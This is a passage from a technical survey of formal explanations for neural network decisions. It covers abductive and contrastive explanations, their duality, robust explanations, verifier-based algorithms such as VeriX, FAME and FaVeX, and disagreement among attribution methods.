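Finding a minimum explanation takes a different algorithm, which learns from counterexamples. Suppose the reasoner finds an input z with a different decision, and let I be the set of features in which z differs from x. Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from I. Otherwise z would agree with x on the whole set and still get a different decision. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. The algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues works as follows:

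1. Begin with an empty collection of sets to hit.
2. Compute a smallest hitting set h for the collection.
3. Ask the reasoner whether h is sufficient. If it is, return h.
4. If it isn't, add the set I from the reasoner's counterexample to the collection and go back to step 2.

The returned set is minimum because every sufficient set hits the whole collection, and no hitting set is smaller than h.

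In the example, h starts empty, and the reasoner might return (0, 0, 0), which differs from (1, 1, 0) in x₁ and x₂. The smallest hitting set for {x₁, x₂} has one member, say x₁. The reasoner then returns (1, 1, 1) as a counterexample to {x₁}, which adds the set {x₃}. Now h = {x₁, x₃}, which is sufficient, so the algorithm stops after three queries. If the counterexample to {x₁} had been (1, 0, 1), the new set would have been {x₂, x₃}, which is easier to hit and so rules out fewer candidates, and the search could have taken five queries.

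In the worst case, the number of queries needed to find a minimum explanation grows exponentially with the number of features, and the explanation is often only a little smaller than a minimal one. On small networks trained on tabular data, Ignatiev and colleagues found that minimal explanations averaged 5.2 of 9 features for a breast cancer dataset and 11.4 of 19 for a hepatitis dataset, while minimum explanations averaged 4.9 and 9.4. They questioned whether minimum explanations were worth the extra time.

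### Contrastive explanations and duality

An abductive explanation explains why the network made its decision, but a refused applicant is more likely to ask why it didn't make the other one. A contrastive explanation answers that question with a minimal set of features that can alter the decision when only they change. Formally, a set Y can alter the decision if some z in Ω agrees with x on every feature outside Y and has f(z) ≠ f(x).

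The example has two contrastive explanations, {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}. Changing x₃ alone gives (1, 1, 1), which changes the decision. Changing both x₁ and x₂ gives (0, 0, 0), which also changes the decision, but changing only one of them does not.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa, so each kind determines the other. In the example, a set that hits both contrastive explanations, {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}, must contain x₃ and at least one of the other two features. The minimal such sets are the abductive explanations, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both abductive explanations are {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}.

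The 2020 paper derives this from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but a direct proof is short. If a set S misses some contrastive explanation Y, then changing only features in Y can alter the decision while every feature in S keeps its value from x, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, some input agrees with x on S but gets a different decision. The features in which that input differs from x contain a contrastive explanation, and S misses it. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. For the other direction, Y can alter the decision exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient, which means that they contain no abductive explanation and so Y hits every one.

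*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations to compute minimum explanations. It collects contrastive examples, then finds a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each. The paper describes this as often more efficient than searching for a minimum explanation directly.

A feature that forms a contrastive explanation by itself must belong to every abductive explanation. In the example, this feature is x₃, which integrated gradients scored zero with the baseline (0, 0, 0). Marques-Silva calls such features necessary. He calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, as x₁ and x₂ do, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. The duality implies that an irrelevant feature appears in no contrastive explanation either.

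In an experiment in the 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge of the picture was often enough to reverse the classification. The program that generated the fakes sometimes left a few grey pixels at the edge, and the classifier had learned to associate them with fakes. Single-feature contrastive explanations revealed this without a list of all the explanations.

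For classifiers with more than two classes, "why not?" can mean "why not some other class?" or "why not this particular class?". The duality holds only for the first question. To answer the second, Ignatiev and colleagues start with all features free and require the desired class as the output. They then go through the features one by one, fixing each at its original value if the desired class remains possible. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) develops a logical framework for answering "why P but not Q?" by computing causes for both P and Q and comparing them.

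### How many explanations a decision has

Decisions on real data can have many more explanations than the two in the example. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation of every decision for tree ensembles trained on six datasets. The average number of abductive explanations per decision ranged from 1.8 for a set of loan records to 59 for the German credit data. Contrastive explanations were usually more numerous but shorter than abductive ones.

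A user who sees one abductive explanation therefore cannot conclude that it is the only one. The complete reason, as *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines it, avoids the arbitrary choice by joining all the abductive explanations with "or". For the approval of (1, 1, 0), it is

x₃ = 0 and (x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1)

The complete reason is unique up to logical equivalence. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes that a decision can have exponentially many abductive explanations, too many to list. If the classifier is a suitable logical circuit, a program can still extract the complete reason in linear time. A trained neural network isn't in this form, and converting it can take a lot of computation.

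### Reading an explanation correctly

A network can still use a feature that an explanation leaves out. In the example, {x₁, x₃} leaves out x₂, but changes in x₂ affect the hidden units, and these effects cancel out only in the output. If x₁ were 0, the approval would depend on x₂.

A feature can belong to an abductive explanation even if changing it alone wouldn't reverse the decision. For example, x₁ belongs to {x₁, x₃}, but changing only x₁ gives (0, 1, 0), which the network also approves. Minimality guarantees only that, with x₃ fixed, some combination of values for x₁ and the features outside the set leads to a refusal. An applicant who wants to know what would reverse a decision needs a contrastive explanation.

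With continuous features, an explanation also applies to fewer inputs than its wording may suggest. The proof for {x₁, x₃} covers applicants with x₁ exactly 1 and x₃ exactly 0. It doesn't establish what happens at x₁ = 0.9 or x₃ = 0.1, even though the network also approves those applicants.

An abductive explanation also doesn't identify a mechanism. Its definition refers only to the function f, and Shih and colleagues stress that a classifier's decision function is independent of its implementation. Two networks that always make the same decisions therefore have the same abductive explanations, even if their internal computations differ completely. A similar property, implementation invariance, is considered a virtue of integrated gradients.

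### Bounded changes

Abductive explanations are often very long because the decision must hold under every possible change. For the pairs of handwritten digits, Ignatiev and colleagues found that minimal explanations contained an average of 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500.

The problem is worse for text. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and an unbounded change can replace it with any other list, including ones that correspond to no word. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) found in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* that in most cases the only sufficient set would then be the whole text, which explains nothing. Even when embeddings could move by only 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" contained every word.

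A robust explanation is a set of words that is sufficient for the model's decision when the embeddings of the other words can change only within a restricted domain. In one version, each of these embeddings may move by a distance of at most ε. In the other, it may take any value in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k most similar words. The box also contains points between those embeddings, so the condition is stricter than if only the k replacements were allowed, but a verifier can check a box more easily. An optimal robust explanation is one with the lowest total cost, where the user assigns each word a positive cost. If all the costs are equal, it is a robust explanation with the fewest words.

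Some other papers use "optimal" in a weaker sense. Wu and colleagues also speak of optimal robust explanations, but their formal definition requires only that no single feature can be left out, so these explanations are minimal but not necessarily minimum.

For the example, let each feature outside the explanation change by at most ε while staying between 0 and 1.

| ε | Minimal robust explanations | Contrastive explanations |
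|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the empty set | none |
| 0.9 | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |
| 1 | {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃} | {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} |

At ε = 0.5, x₁ and x₂ are each at least 0.5 and x₃ is at most 0.5, so the network approves every input in the domain and no feature needs to stay fixed. The empty set stops being sufficient at ε = 0.75, where x₁ + x₂ can fall to 0.5 and the score to zero. At ε = 0.9, x₁ and x₂ can both fall to 0.1, and the network then refuses, so one of them has to stay at 1. Debt (x₃) can rise only to 0.9, which is too low to trigger the penalty. From ε = 0.98 on, debt can rise high enough to veto approval, so every explanation includes x₃.

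The duality holds in each row, because its proof applies to any domain. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) also proves it for modified versions of both kinds of explanation. When explanations tie, feature costs can decide between them. If x₁ has cost 2 and x₂ has cost 1, the optimal robust explanation at ε = 0.9 is {x₂}.

A short robust explanation may therefore reflect a simple decision or merely a small ε, so readers need to know ε to interpret the explanation's length. Wu and colleagues varied ε for a picture of a handwritten 0. As they lowered it from 100% to 5% of the pixel range, more and more pixels dropped out of the explanation, and at 1% none were left. An empty explanation proves that no change of that size can alter the decision, but it doesn't show which pixels matter. Wu and colleagues admit that choosing ε is difficult.

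La Malfa and colleagues also use robust explanations to look for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, within the domain can alter it. This happens exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word. If all the other words together are not sufficient for the decision, then by monotonicity no subset of them is. In one film review that mentions Austin Powers, every robust explanation included a protected name.

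The proof behind an abductive explanation is just as valid when the network's decision is wrong. One of La Malfa and colleagues' networks classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. They inferred from the explanation that the network had treated "not" as a negative signal and did not account for the double negation.

### Anchor precision

A robust explanation E can be read as a rule that fixes each feature in E at its value in x. La Malfa and colleagues prove that this rule has an anchor precision of 1 under any distribution that produces only inputs in the domain. Any such input that satisfies the rule agrees with x on E, so by the definition of a robust explanation it gets the same decision as x. The probability of keeping the decision, given the rule, is therefore 1.

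Under a continuous distribution, such a rule has zero coverage unless E is empty, so its precision must be defined over samples that keep the features in E fixed and vary only the others.

In the example, {x₁} is a robust explanation at ε = 0.9, so it has precision 1 for any distribution that keeps x₁ and x₂ at 0.1 or more and x₃ at 0.9 or less. A uniform distribution over the whole cube goes beyond these limits, and the precision falls to 0.98. {x₁, x₃} is sufficient over the whole cube, so it has precision 1 under every distribution on the cube.

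A rule can have a precision of 1 without being a robust explanation. At ε = 0.98, with x₁ fixed at 1, the network refuses only if x₃ is exactly 0.98. That value has probability zero under a uniform distribution over the domain, so the rule "x₁ = 1" has a precision of 1. The rule still isn't a robust explanation, because the network refuses the input (1, 1, 0.98). This also happens in practice. La Malfa and colleagues found that most anchors with high estimated precision were not robust.

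## How are abductive explanations computed for neural networks, and how far do they scale?

The deletion algorithm and the hitting-set search both rely on a reasoner that checks whether a set of features is sufficient. For a neural network, the reasoner is a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that the network has some property for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. Researchers most often verify robustness, meaning that no small change to an input alters the decision.

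A sufficiency check is a robustness query with some features fixed. To check the set {x₁, x₃} for the approved input (1, 1, 0) of the example network, the verifier searches the points (1, x₂, 0) with x₂ between 0 and 1 for a counterexample, which would be a point where g ≤ 0.

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. All the verifiers described below are sound, but most of the fast ones are incomplete.

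### Encoding a ReLU exactly

Ignatiev and colleagues translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need work. Let a be the sum that enters a unit and y the unit's output. The encoding adds a variable s for the negative part of a, and a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

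- a = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

When z = 1, y must be 0 and a equals −s, so the unit is off. When z = 0, s must be 0 and y equals a, so the unit passes its input on. Without the switch, the first line would allow incorrect solutions such as a = 1 with y = 3 and s = 2.

For the check on {x₁, x₃}, the three hidden units give

- 1 + x₂ = y₁ − s₁
- x₂ = y₂ − s₂
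- −0.96 = y₃ − s₃

and the solver looks for values with y₁ − y₂ − 25y₃ − 0.5 ≤ 0. The switches force y₁ = 1 + x₂, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = 0, so the left side is always 0.5. No solution exists, which proves that {x₁, x₃} is sufficient.

Three units have eight possible switch settings, and n units have 2ⁿ. Solvers rule out most settings without trying them, but in bad cases the work still grows exponentially with n.

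### Bounding the output

Computing bounds on the output without deciding any switches takes less computation. The crudest version tracks an interval for each unit. In the same check, h₁ lies between 1 and 2, h₂ between 0 and 1, and h₃ is 0, so the lowest output these intervals allow is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. The check fails, although the true output is 0.5 throughout, because separate intervals don't reflect that h₁ and h₂ rise together.

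Linear bound propagation keeps this information by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of constants. If the input a of a ReLU is never negative in the region, the unit's output is exactly a, and if a is never positive, the output is exactly 0. If a runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

α·a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The right side is the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph. Substituting these bounds layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives one linear function of the features that bounds the output across the whole region. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find, since each feature simply goes to one end of its range. For {x₁, x₃}, the method gives g ≥ (1 + x₂) − x₂ − 0.5 = 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

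### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds can also be too loose. Take the refused input (1, 1, 1), where g = −0.5. The set {x₃} is sufficient for this refusal, because the debt penalty is then 1 and the other two features contribute at most 1. To prove it, the verifier has to show that

g = x₁ + x₂ − h₂ − 1.5

is never positive. The input to h₂ runs from −1 to 1. If the verifier bounds h₂ from below with α = 0, it gets g ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, which can be as high as 0.5, so the result is inconclusive.

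It can then split the problem into two cases. If h₂ is active, it equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, and g is −0.5. If h₂ is inactive, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, and g is at most −0.5. Both cases are safe, so {x₃} is sufficient. (Choosing α = 1 would have made the split unnecessary, and some verifiers adjust α for this reason.)

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, splits on an undecided ReLU if they are inconclusive, and repeats this for each case. It also tests particular inputs to look for a counterexample. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as the basis of most modern verifiers. Branch and bound is complete in principle, but each split can double the number of cases, so users set a time limit.

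### What a timeout does to an explanation

The deletion algorithm may drop a feature only when the verifier proves that the remaining features are sufficient, so it keeps the feature if the verifier runs out of time. Suppose the algorithm explains the refusal of (1, 1, 1) using a verifier with α = 0 and no time for splits, and takes the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. It can drop x₁, because with x₂ = 1 the input to h₂ is never negative and the bounds are exact. The verifier then fails to prove that {x₃} is sufficient, so the algorithm keeps x₂. It also keeps x₃, since (1, 1, 0) is approved. The result, {x₂, x₃}, is sufficient but not minimal, because {x₃} is sufficient on its own.

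Wu and colleagues prove in general that a sound verifier is enough to make the explanation sufficient, but that minimality also requires a complete one. To measure the difference, they ran their system, VeriX, with a complete verifier and then with linear bounds alone. For handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, using linear bounds alone increased the average explanation from 181 to 331 of 784 pixels and reduced the time from 175 to 106 seconds. For photographs of traffic signs, the average grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, because the permitted changes were only 0.5% and linear bounds are usually conclusive over such small regions.

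When an incomplete verifier produces a long explanation, the network may therefore depend on all those pixels, or the verifier may have failed to show that some of them are unnecessary.

### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in time polynomial in the network's size. Computing a minimal explanation takes one such decision per feature.

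Finding a minimum explanation is harder still. To decide whether some sufficient set has at most k features, an algorithm has to search over sets of features and, for each set, over all the inputs that agree with x on it. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect, no algorithm can always find a minimum explanation with only a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver.

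These results concern the worst case, and real queries are often much easier. Even in the first experiments, though, minimum explanations took longer to find than minimal ones. Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. For tables with 9 to 32 features, a mixed-integer solver found a minimal explanation in under a second on average. For one dataset with 13 features, the average rose from 0.3 seconds for a minimal explanation to 5.1 seconds for a minimum one, and for three datasets the program couldn't find minimum explanations for all the rows within half an hour.

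Images were harder to explain. For a network that distinguished two handwritten digits, computing a minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average, and computing a minimum explanation did not finish within an hour. Another type of solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic, found neither kind of explanation for these images within an hour.

### VeriX and VeriX+

VeriX can handle larger networks because it computes robust explanations and replaces the general-purpose solver with Marabou, a verifier built for neural networks. The 181-pixel explanations came from a network with two hidden layers of ten units. For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, computing an explanation took 14 minutes per image at ε = 0.5%.

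Each pixel in a VeriX explanation comes with a counterexample when the verifier is complete, because the algorithm keeps a pixel only after the verifier has found an altered image with a different decision. The user can see from these images what each pixel helps to rule out. In one explanation of a handwritten 1, some dark background pixels helped to rule out an 8, and others a 5 or a 2.

The method also works for networks that output a number, where the verifier checks that the output changes by no more than a chosen amount. Wu and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, using pictures from a wing-mounted camera. The explanations contained the painted lines and sometimes a stretch of bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, where the absence of a line is also evidence about the aircraft's position.

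Running times rose steeply with network size. At ε = 3%, explaining one image took 83 minutes for a convolutional digit network with complete verification. With linear bounds alone, VeriX took 31 minutes per image for a digit network with about 51,000 ReLUs and 2.4 hours for a traffic-sign network with about 106,000. Explanations computed with linear bounds alone are proven sufficient but may not be minimal.

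VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, changes the order in which the algorithm tries to drop pixels and how many it tests at once. To rank the pixels, VeriX+ lets each one vary over its whole permitted range, where VeriX alters it only once, and uses the resulting lower bound on the predicted class's score. It then runs a binary search, testing half the pixels together rather than one by one. If the verifier proves that the whole batch can vary, one query replaces hundreds. If it can't, the algorithm halves the batch and tries again.

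*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compared these strategies using the same verifier. For a digit network with 20 hidden units and ε = 0.1, binary search cut the average time from 183 to 65 seconds and left the explanations at 71 pixels. The order had a greater effect on explanation size. On a traffic-sign network with 20 hidden units, explanations averaged 737 pixels with the VeriX order and 357 with the VeriX+ order. Both orders gave sufficient explanations, so judging the network by explanation length would lead to very different conclusions depending on the order used.

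### Explaining a smaller network first

Another way to speed up the queries is to run them on a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges hidden units that behave similarly within the region under test. For each class, the merged network outputs an interval that is guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the lower end of the predicted class's interval stays above the upper end of every other class's interval, the original network must also score the predicted class highest. A set that is sufficient for the merged network is therefore sufficient for the original.

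A small example from the paper shows that the converse fails. A network with three inputs and three hidden units assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2, with a score of 46 against 15 for class 1. The table gives the range of each score when only some features keep their values.

| Features held | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
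| 2 and 3 | all three units merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| 3 | all three units merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 | two units merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

Feature 3 is sufficient on its own, but the smallest network is too coarse for the algorithm to prove this. When a query fails in this way, the algorithm runs the original network on the counterexample from the merged network. If the original also changes its decision, the feature being tested has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the counterexample is an artefact of the merging, and the algorithm splits some merged units apart and repeats the query. In the worst case it ends up with the original network, so given enough time it finds the same minimal explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm.

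On three image datasets, this reduced the average time by 36% to 56%. The average fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. The benefit was larger when time was limited. After 100 seconds, explanations of digits averaged 204 pixels with the new method and 409 without it.

The tests also show a trade-off in how far to shrink the network. With the same 100 seconds and a fixed size, a network reduced to 10% of its units gave explanations of 507 pixels, one reduced to 50% gave 286, and one reduced to 90% gave 373. The smallest network is quick to verify but fails to free many pixels, and the largest runs out of time. Bassan and colleagues suggest that users can learn something from the sequence of shrinking explanations. That seems doubtful, since the early explanations partly reflect which units the program happened to merge.

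### Freeing many features at once

The deletion algorithm tests features one at a time, and testing them all in parallel would be much faster. Parallel tests can identify features to keep. If freeing one feature alone allows a counterexample, freeing others as well can't remove it, so the algorithm can add every such feature to the explanation at once.

Dropping features in parallel can give a wrong result. In the example, {x₂, x₃} is sufficient for the approval of (1, 1, 0), so x₁ can vary freely while x₂ and x₃ are fixed. Likewise, x₂ can vary freely while x₁ and x₃ are fixed. Two parallel checks would report both features as irrelevant, and a program that then dropped both would keep only {x₃}, which allows the refused input (0, 0, 0).

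*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a certificate for a whole group of features. Unlike a yes-or-no answer from a verifier, linear bounds show how much of the safety margin each feature can use up. Suppose the verifier has found a linear function that lies below g throughout the region. Each feature can lower this function by at most a certain amount within its permitted range. Because the function is linear, these maximum reductions add up, so if their total for a group is less than the function's value at x, g stays positive however the features in the group vary together.

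For (1, 1, 0), the calculation depends on the perturbation domain.

| Domain | Lower bound on g | Budget | Costs of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes of at most 0.9 | 0.444(x₁ + x₂) − 0.389 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| whole cube | 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 − x₃ | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| whole cube, at most one feature changed | 0.5 − x₃ | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the first row, x₁ and x₃ together use 0.4, which is within the budget, so the program can free both, leaving {x₂}. Adding x₂ would raise the total to 0.8, which exceeds the budget, so the certificate prevents the mistake that parallel checks would make.

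In the second row, any single feature uses up the whole budget, so the program can't free anything. The bound is too loose because it has to hold even when all three features change at once. FAME's remedy, shown in the third row, is to compute the bound only for inputs where at most m features differ from x, and then to free at most m features. With m = 1, neither x₁ nor x₂ uses any of the budget, so the program can free one of them, say x₁. It then recomputes the bound with x₁ free, finds nothing more to free, and returns {x₂, x₃}, which is a correct abductive explanation.

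With two classes, the largest group consists of the features that each use the least of the budget, so sorting features by how much they use is enough to find it. With more classes, each rival class has its own budget, and choosing the largest group becomes a knapsack problem with several weight limits, which is NP-hard. FAME picks features greedily, each time taking the one whose largest share of any budget is smallest. In a single round, this came within about nine pixels of the optimum on average and was roughly ten times as fast as solving the knapsack problem exactly.

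Boumazouza and colleagues argue that choosing a fixed order of features is circular, because a good order requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their costs are also a kind of importance score, but the program recomputes them after every round.

The result is minimal only relative to the bounds, meaning the verifier can't certify the removal of any other single feature. An exact verifier may still find more features to remove, so the full method finishes with a run of VeriX+. The table compares the full method with VeriX+ alone.

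| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME gave smaller explanations on three of the four networks and larger ones on the fourth. Each network has only 20 ReLUs, though Boumazouza and colleagues call them medium- to large-scale.

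The paper's experiment with ResNet-2B is a better test of scale. ResNet-2B is a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers, and it classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Each pixel could change by at most 2/255. The exact method ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed only 5.5 pixels on average, because linear bounds loosen as they pass through more layers. Repeated rounds freed 476 pixels in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, leaving an explanation of about 548. The complete method adds a step that can only free more pixels, yet the paper reports an average of 241 freed pixels for it and doesn't explain the drop. That figure would leave an explanation of 783 pixels, about three quarters of the picture.

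### FaVeX and the features nobody can decide

On large networks, the time limit increasingly determines the result. De Palma and colleagues computed standard robust explanations for a convolutional digit network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query and pixel changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range. The explanations averaged 452 of 784 pixels and took about four hours each. The verifier found no counterexamples. Every pixel in the explanations was included because a query had timed out, so there was no evidence that any of them mattered.

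They therefore propose reporting three groups of features:

- Invariant features can all vary together, and the verifier has proved that the decision stays the same.
- Counterfactual features are those for which the verifier found an input with a different decision.
- Unknown features are those for which it reached no verdict.

The counterfactual and unknown features together form a proven robust explanation. Under the new definition, a feature that causes a timeout may vary in all later queries, whereas the standard method keeps it fixed. This enlarges the region the verifier searches, which makes counterexamples easier to find. If the verifier is complete, no features are unknown and the definition reduces to the usual minimal explanation.

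For the same digit network, the new explanations averaged 457 pixels, of which 207 were counterfactual and 249 unknown. Computing them took 74 minutes instead of four hours, because finding a counterexample is quicker than waiting for a timeout.

Labelling a feature counterfactual doesn't prove that the explanation needs it, because the counterexample may also rely on changes to unknown features. In the paper's example, a small tumour classifier with nine inputs, the standard method proves that the eighth feature can vary, while the new method labels it counterfactual. The counterexample does show that the other counterfactual features are not sufficient by themselves.

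FaVeX, the algorithm for computing these explanations, gains speed in three ways. It starts with the binary search of VeriX+ but tests features one at a time after the first one it can't free, because large batches rarely succeed after that point. It starts each counterexample search from the most promising input of the previous search and changes only the newly freed feature. It also begins each verifier query with the same split into cases that the verifier used for the previous query.

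The last idea resembles the method of Elsaleh and colleagues, who store conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive units that the verifier has ruled out. A conflict stays valid for any later query whose region lies inside the earlier one, so the verifier can skip that combination. Their speedups reach 1.9 times across three tasks, including finding minimal sufficient sets. FaVeX's regions usually grow from one query to the next, so it reuses only the list of cases and recomputes the bounds for each one.

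For the digit network with 20 hidden units, these changes cut the time from 65 seconds with binary search to 21 seconds. On small networks, most of the gain came from the narrower search for counterexamples. Reusing the splits made computing explanations about 1.7 times as fast for some networks with 100 hidden units but did not help on the convolutional networks. The next table shows FaVeX's averages for handwritten digits.

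| Hidden ReLUs | ε | Images tested | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The first two rows are standard robust explanations, and the last two use the new definition. Because ε rises with network size, the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. The averages are also rough, since they cover only three images. The two largest networks were easier to verify than most networks of their size because they were trained for provable robustness. On colour photographs, explaining the largest network's decisions took 109 minutes per image even with the new definition, and the explanations averaged 733 pixels.

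### Networks that make the proof cheap

Instead of improving the verifier, one can choose a network that is easy to verify. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ)

Suppose there are two classes and a positive score means approval. Freeing feature j can then lower the score by at most fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the lowest value of fⱼ on its range. FAME uses the same kind of maximum drop, but here it is exact. Because the features don't interact, the maximum drop from freeing a group of features is the sum of the maximum drops for its members.

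An approval therefore holds for all values of the freed features exactly when their drops, the most that each can lower the score, add up to less than F(x). Freeing features from the smallest drop upwards, while the total stays below F(x), leaves a minimum explanation, because no other group of the same size has a smaller total. The verifier only has to minimise n functions of one variable, after which sorting the drops gives the order. For example, if F(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.5, the score at (1, 1, 0) is 1.5 and the drops are 1, 1 and 2. Either x₁ or x₂ can be freed, but not both, so {x₂, x₃} and {x₁, x₃} are the minimum explanations.

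With more than two classes, checking a given set is still easy, but finding the smallest one involves the same knapsack problem as in FAME. A larger drawback is that an additive model can't represent every decision. For example, it can't approve applicants who have exactly one of two features and refuse those with both or neither. F(1, 0) and F(0, 1) would have to be positive and F(0, 0) and F(1, 1) would not, but in an additive model F(1, 0) + F(0, 1) always equals F(0, 0) + F(1, 1). Additive models are therefore an option for some tabular data, where features often contribute roughly separately, but they are poorly suited to raw images or text, where a single pixel or word means little without its neighbours.

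### The distance to language models

The largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested has 17.2 million parameters. Llama 3 8B, the language model that Yu and colleagues explained with anchors, has more than 450 times as many, and it is small by current standards. Computing an explanation already takes over an hour per image for a network trained to be verifiable, so a larger computer won't make models of that size feasible.

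Architecture is an obstacle as well as size. Language models are transformers, whose attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities together and pass the results through exponential functions. They are therefore not piecewise linear, so the exact ReLU encoding doesn't apply. Linear bounds still exist for these operations, but they add looseness in every layer, and ResNet-2B already shows how much a few layers can loosen the bounds.

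None of the running times above is for a transformer. De Palma and colleagues think better verifiers are needed before other architectures can be explained, and expect that text may require substantial changes to the methods because it consists of discrete words. La Malfa and colleagues computed robust explanations for text using much smaller classifiers, and even then the explanation was sometimes the whole sentence.

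## Do the families agree, and how often do heuristic explanations fail a formal check?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one explanation method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They objected when two methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or gave the same feature opposite signs. Differences in the raw numbers didn't bother them, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

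### How much the scores disagree

Krishna and colleagues defined six measures of agreement based on these complaints. They applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, on models for tabular, text and image data. They ran the sampling methods until the scores stabilized, or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise can explain little of their results.

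One neural network used seven facts about a criminal defendant to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, would rate the defendant high risk. Ten of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations on several inputs, which means that features near the top of one method's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's. The overlap between their top-five lists suggested more agreement, but two lists of five features picked at random from the seven would share 3.6 features on average.

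Agreement was worse on text. For a network that assigned news articles to topics, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Their definitions explain this. For a linear model with weights wᵢ and a baseline of zero, the first pair returns wᵢ and the second returns wᵢxᵢ, so the pairs can rank the features in opposite orders. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models lead the methods to different false explanations. That may be true, but the linear case shows that methods can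 disagree even when no explanation is false. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

A single method can also give conflicting explanations when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which covers models that detect floods in radar images, describes how occlusion scores change with the way the image is altered. It also warns that explanations in close agreement can all be wrong. In the example network, for instance, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME all give debt a score of zero at (1, 1, 0) when zeros are the replacement values, yet raising debt to 1 overturns the approval.

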